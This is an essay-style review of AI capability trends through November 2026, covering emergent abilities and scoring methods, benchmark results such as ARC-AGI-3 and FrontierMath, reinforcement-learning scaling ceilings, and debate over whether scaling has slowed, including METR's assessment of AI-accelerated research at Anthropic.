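| 1 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 4% |
| 100 | 5% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 1.25% | 69% |

On a test with 100 such problems, the smallest model would usually score zero, and people might conclude that it lacked the ability entirely.

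In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google listed many abilities that seemed absent in small models and present in large ones, and called them emergent. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that most of these apparent jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers. GPT-3's arithmetic seemed to improve suddenly when only fully correct answers counted, but it improved smoothly when nearly correct answers got partial credit. On BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the apparent jumps occurred with two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

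The choice of scoring method can't explain every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tests stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when they used a continuous measure. The network that learned addition modulo 113 also improved abruptly on new sums. A model trained on a broad collection of text could go through many such transitions at different times while its average loss fell smoothly.

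I think Schaeffer's explanation is right for many of the published cases, but the jumps still matter. Someone who needs a working program can't use one that is 97% correct. The explanation is mainly useful for forecasting, because researchers can track partial credit in small models before any of them gets a full answer right.

Accuracy can also fall while the task loss improves, because the loss depends only on the probability given to the right answer. Suppose a larger model raises that probability from 10% to 30%, but raises the probability of a plausible wrong answer from 5% to 40%. Its loss falls from 3.3 bits to 1.7, but it now chooses the wrong answer.

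### The record up to November 2026

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines more than fifty tests into one score per model. It estimates how difficult each test is from the results of models that took several tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Globaia, which publishes charts of Epoch AI's data, the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

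The index rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), about 18 a year from there to GPT-5 (August 2025), and about 19 a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in a September 2026 edition. Epoch AI refits all the scores whenever it adds models or tests, so a model's score can differ by a few points between editions.

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. GPT-5.5 then reached about 75%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 88%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September.

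Models have improved most suddenly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no previous experience solved all 135 games. The scores below come from tests by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, which used its own general-purpose software (the "harness") to connect each model to the game.

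| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best at the launch in March 2026 | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% |

GPT-5.6 came out three months after GPT-5.5. It scored 7.8% on games that people reliably solve, nearly 20 times its predecessor's score, and Alberto Romero's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that result both scandalously good and scandalously bad. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's result and puts the cost of the test at $26,000. The harness used for Astra lets a model keep notes as it plays.

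Part of the steepness comes from the scoring formula. To score each level, the number of actions a good human player needed is divided by the number the model needed, and the result is squared, up to a maximum of 1. A model that finished every level with 3.6 times as many actions as the human would score about 8%, and one that needed 1.8 times as many would score about 31%. Halving the number of actions therefore quadruples the score. But Opus 5 also solved five games that no model had solved before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, so its gain didn't come only from using fewer actions.

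A model's score can also rise without further training. The ARC-AGI-3 harness originally discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running the same model with settings that keep its reasoning and summarise older material when the context gets too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the score rose from 7.8% on the official harness to 38.3%. This is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI claims only a tripling, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games. François Chollet, who created the test, accepted such settings as long as they are available to everyone and weren't designed for ARC-AGI-3.

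Training aimed at similar puzzles may explain part of Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public. The gain was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 did very well on a Witness game built from common mechanics, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. This pattern fits training on the genre, though it doesn't show what data Anthropic used.

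Models with high test scores can't yet do an employee's work reliably. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two that top the Capabilities Index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reported that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game.

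New models are still improving on professional tasks. In OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November 2026, scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. The test measures assignments with several steps, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

### How much of the rise came from pretraining

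OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first widely available model that used reinforcement learning to produce long written reasoning before it answered. Since then, the best score on the Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way, according to Epoch AI. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress became 90% faster in April 2024, five months before o1-preview's release, so the timing matches only roughly.

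Epoch AI compared several ways of describing progress on three measures of ability. The best one gave reasoning models a separate trend, with a one-time jump followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. Progress on a fourth measure, based on machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, did not accelerate. Reinforcement learning, long reasoning and greater use of computation when answering all spread within a few months of each other, so these trends don't show how much each contributed.

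Some improvements clearly didn't come mainly from more pretraining. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87.3%. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because its answers are easy to check.

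Models without long reasoning still improve by 6 points a year, so these results don't show that pretraining has stopped helping. That figure may also understate what pretraining now adds, because developers have put much of their effort into reasoning models, whose gains depend partly on pretraining.

Researchers at AI companies have given conflicting accounts of the gains from scaling. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters in November 2024 that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. A year later, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited Gemini 3 to better pretraining and better later training, and said there were "no walls in sight". Vinyals was describing the whole training process, including new data and methods, so both men could be right about what they had seen. Neither gave measurements that outsiders could check.

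The most detailed evidence is mostly unpublished. From August to October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving, with access to data on the strength and efficiency of both pretraining and reinforcement learning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't tell from the public version how much each kind of training contributed.

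The results METR could publish show faster progress overall. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the Capabilities Index before October 2025, and about 29 points a year afterwards. The new rate is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speedup. METR attributes most of the current speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

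Including other companies' models in the estimate lowers the speedup to 1.4 times. METR thinks this lower figure is more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and was partly catching up, but too low if the rivals had tuned their earlier models to the tests.

### The ceiling on a reinforcement-learning run

In reinforcement learning, developers usually measure the share of problems the model solves, which can't exceed 100%. A training run may level off far below that, for reasons unrelated to the irreducible loss of text.

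Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the share solved after training with computation C as

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where R₀ is the share solved at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. They found that this curve fitted more reliably than a power law.

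Suppose a model starts at 20%, and a developer can choose between two training recipes, both with B = 1. The slow recipe has a ceiling of 60% and makes half its gain by 10,000 hours of computing on one graphics processor. The fast recipe has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain by 3,000 hours. After 10,000 hours, the fast recipe is ahead, with 43% against 40%. After 100,000 hours, the slow recipe is ahead, with 56% against 49%, so a developer who compared them only in short runs would choose the worse recipe for a long run.

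In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, many popular adjustments changed only the speed of learning. These included the order of the problems, how the loss was averaged over answers, and how rewards were rescaled. Other changes affected the ceiling. Rounding caused the software that wrote the answers and the software that updated the network to give slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Calculating the last layer more precisely to reduce this mismatch raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger batches of problems and longer reasoning also raised the ceiling, though they could slow progress at first.

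The size of the pretrained network made the biggest difference. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, reports that a network using 17 billion parameters per token overtook one using 8 billion after a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. The two networks also differ in design, so size may not account for the whole gain. The result still suggests that better pretraining can raise the limit on later reinforcement learning, since a stronger predictor starts with more right answers for training to reinforce.

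The ceiling applies to one network and one recipe on problems similar to those in training. It doesn't limit reinforcement learning in general, and it is hard to measure. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the levelling-off usually appears only late in training, beyond what most research groups can afford. Before then, a formula without a ceiling fits about as well:

$$R(C)=R_0+B_{\text{lin}}\log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

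where C_ref is a reference amount of computation. For the slow recipe above, a straight line of this kind can stay within 1 percentage point of the S-shaped curve from about 3,300 to 30,000 hours. At a million hours, the S-shaped curve gives 60% and the line gives 86%. The two formulas could extrapolate to twice the measured computation very reliably in mathematics, but did less well in coding and planning, where training was noisier.

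In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the slopes in OpenAI's charts for o1 and found that using 100 times as much computation to answer questions improved the score about as much as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Other estimates suggested that the computation used for answering must grow about 1,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in training, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. Ord concluded that getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning alone would take about a million times as much of it.

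At first, developers could expand reinforcement learning without adding much to the training budget, because it used only a small fraction of it. When reinforcement learning uses 1% of the budget, increasing it tenfold raises the total by 9%. Once it uses half, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord therefore expected the easy gains to end soon.

I think this is a good argument against relying on more of the same training, but the figure of a million is very uncertain because it combines slopes from a few charts for an early model with a separate estimate of how training trades off against answering. Better recipes, harder problems and stronger pretrained networks can all change the curve. Some combination of these seems to have changed it in 2026, since METR ruled out faster growth in computation as the cause of that year's improvements at Anthropic.

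### The dispute over whether scaling has slowed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Scaling Myths* (2024) that scaling laws predict the fall in loss, and that no comparable law exists for the abilities users care about. They saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence. The 11-point error on ARC-Challenge supports their first point, because Bhagia and colleagues used a careful method and were forecasting for a model only ten times larger than the biggest one they had fitted.

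The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the related argument that scaling laws, like Moore's law for computer chips, are observations that may stop holding. A sceptic can add that developers train models on whatever they can check automatically, so scores on mathematics and programming tests rise faster than general ability. Opus 5's uneven results on unfamiliar puzzles are consistent with this, as is the failure of all six models to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees. If Ord is right about costs, improving models in one field after another will also become expensive.

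Optimists can answer that the index has kept rising even as developers completely changed how they get their gains. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning may each have diminishing returns, but companies can combine them and add new methods. The index includes more than fifty tests, so training for one would have only a small effect on the total. AI systems also increasingly help with the research, and METR guesses that they account for about 80% of the recent speedup at Anthropic.

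Money for computation hasn't run short either. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold per year in 2026. More revenue pays for more computation, which can produce better models and more revenue. This cycle could continue for some time even if each improvement costs more than the last.

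The evidence so far favours the optimists' view that progress as a whole has not slowed. It is a much weaker test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, which is about scaling alone. Nobody has scaled pretraining alone since 2024 and published the result, and progress in systems that also learn from rewards can't refute that claim.

Several sceptical predictions have done badly. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, and the index has risen by 52 points since GPT-4 came out. That year he also listed things that AI wouldn't be able to do in 2029, including converting arbitrary mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that its new model did this for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. One example doesn't show that the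 model can convert arbitrary proofs, and mathematicians had already been working on a formal version of this one, but Marcus's prediction now looks much less safe.

Some optimists were badly wrong too. In April 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than the smartest human within two years, and probably by 2025. In November 2026, the best models still fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff. People who expected each new generation to come mainly from a much larger pretraining run were also wrong about GPT-5.

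Forecasters who followed the field closely then underestimated how much progress would accelerate in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for predicting very fast progress, but three months before METR's report, even its most bullish member gave a speedup like the one METR reported less than a 4% chance, according to Globaia.

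Faster progress over one year may not last. Globaia describes an analysis by writers at *Scheme*, who point out that the data fit a one-time jump as well as a process in which each improvement speeds up the next. If one larger training run caused the jump, they think AI itself may have sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, but the measured pace of progress had only doubled. Either the staff overestimate the benefit, or most of the work that AI speeds up isn't what limits progress.
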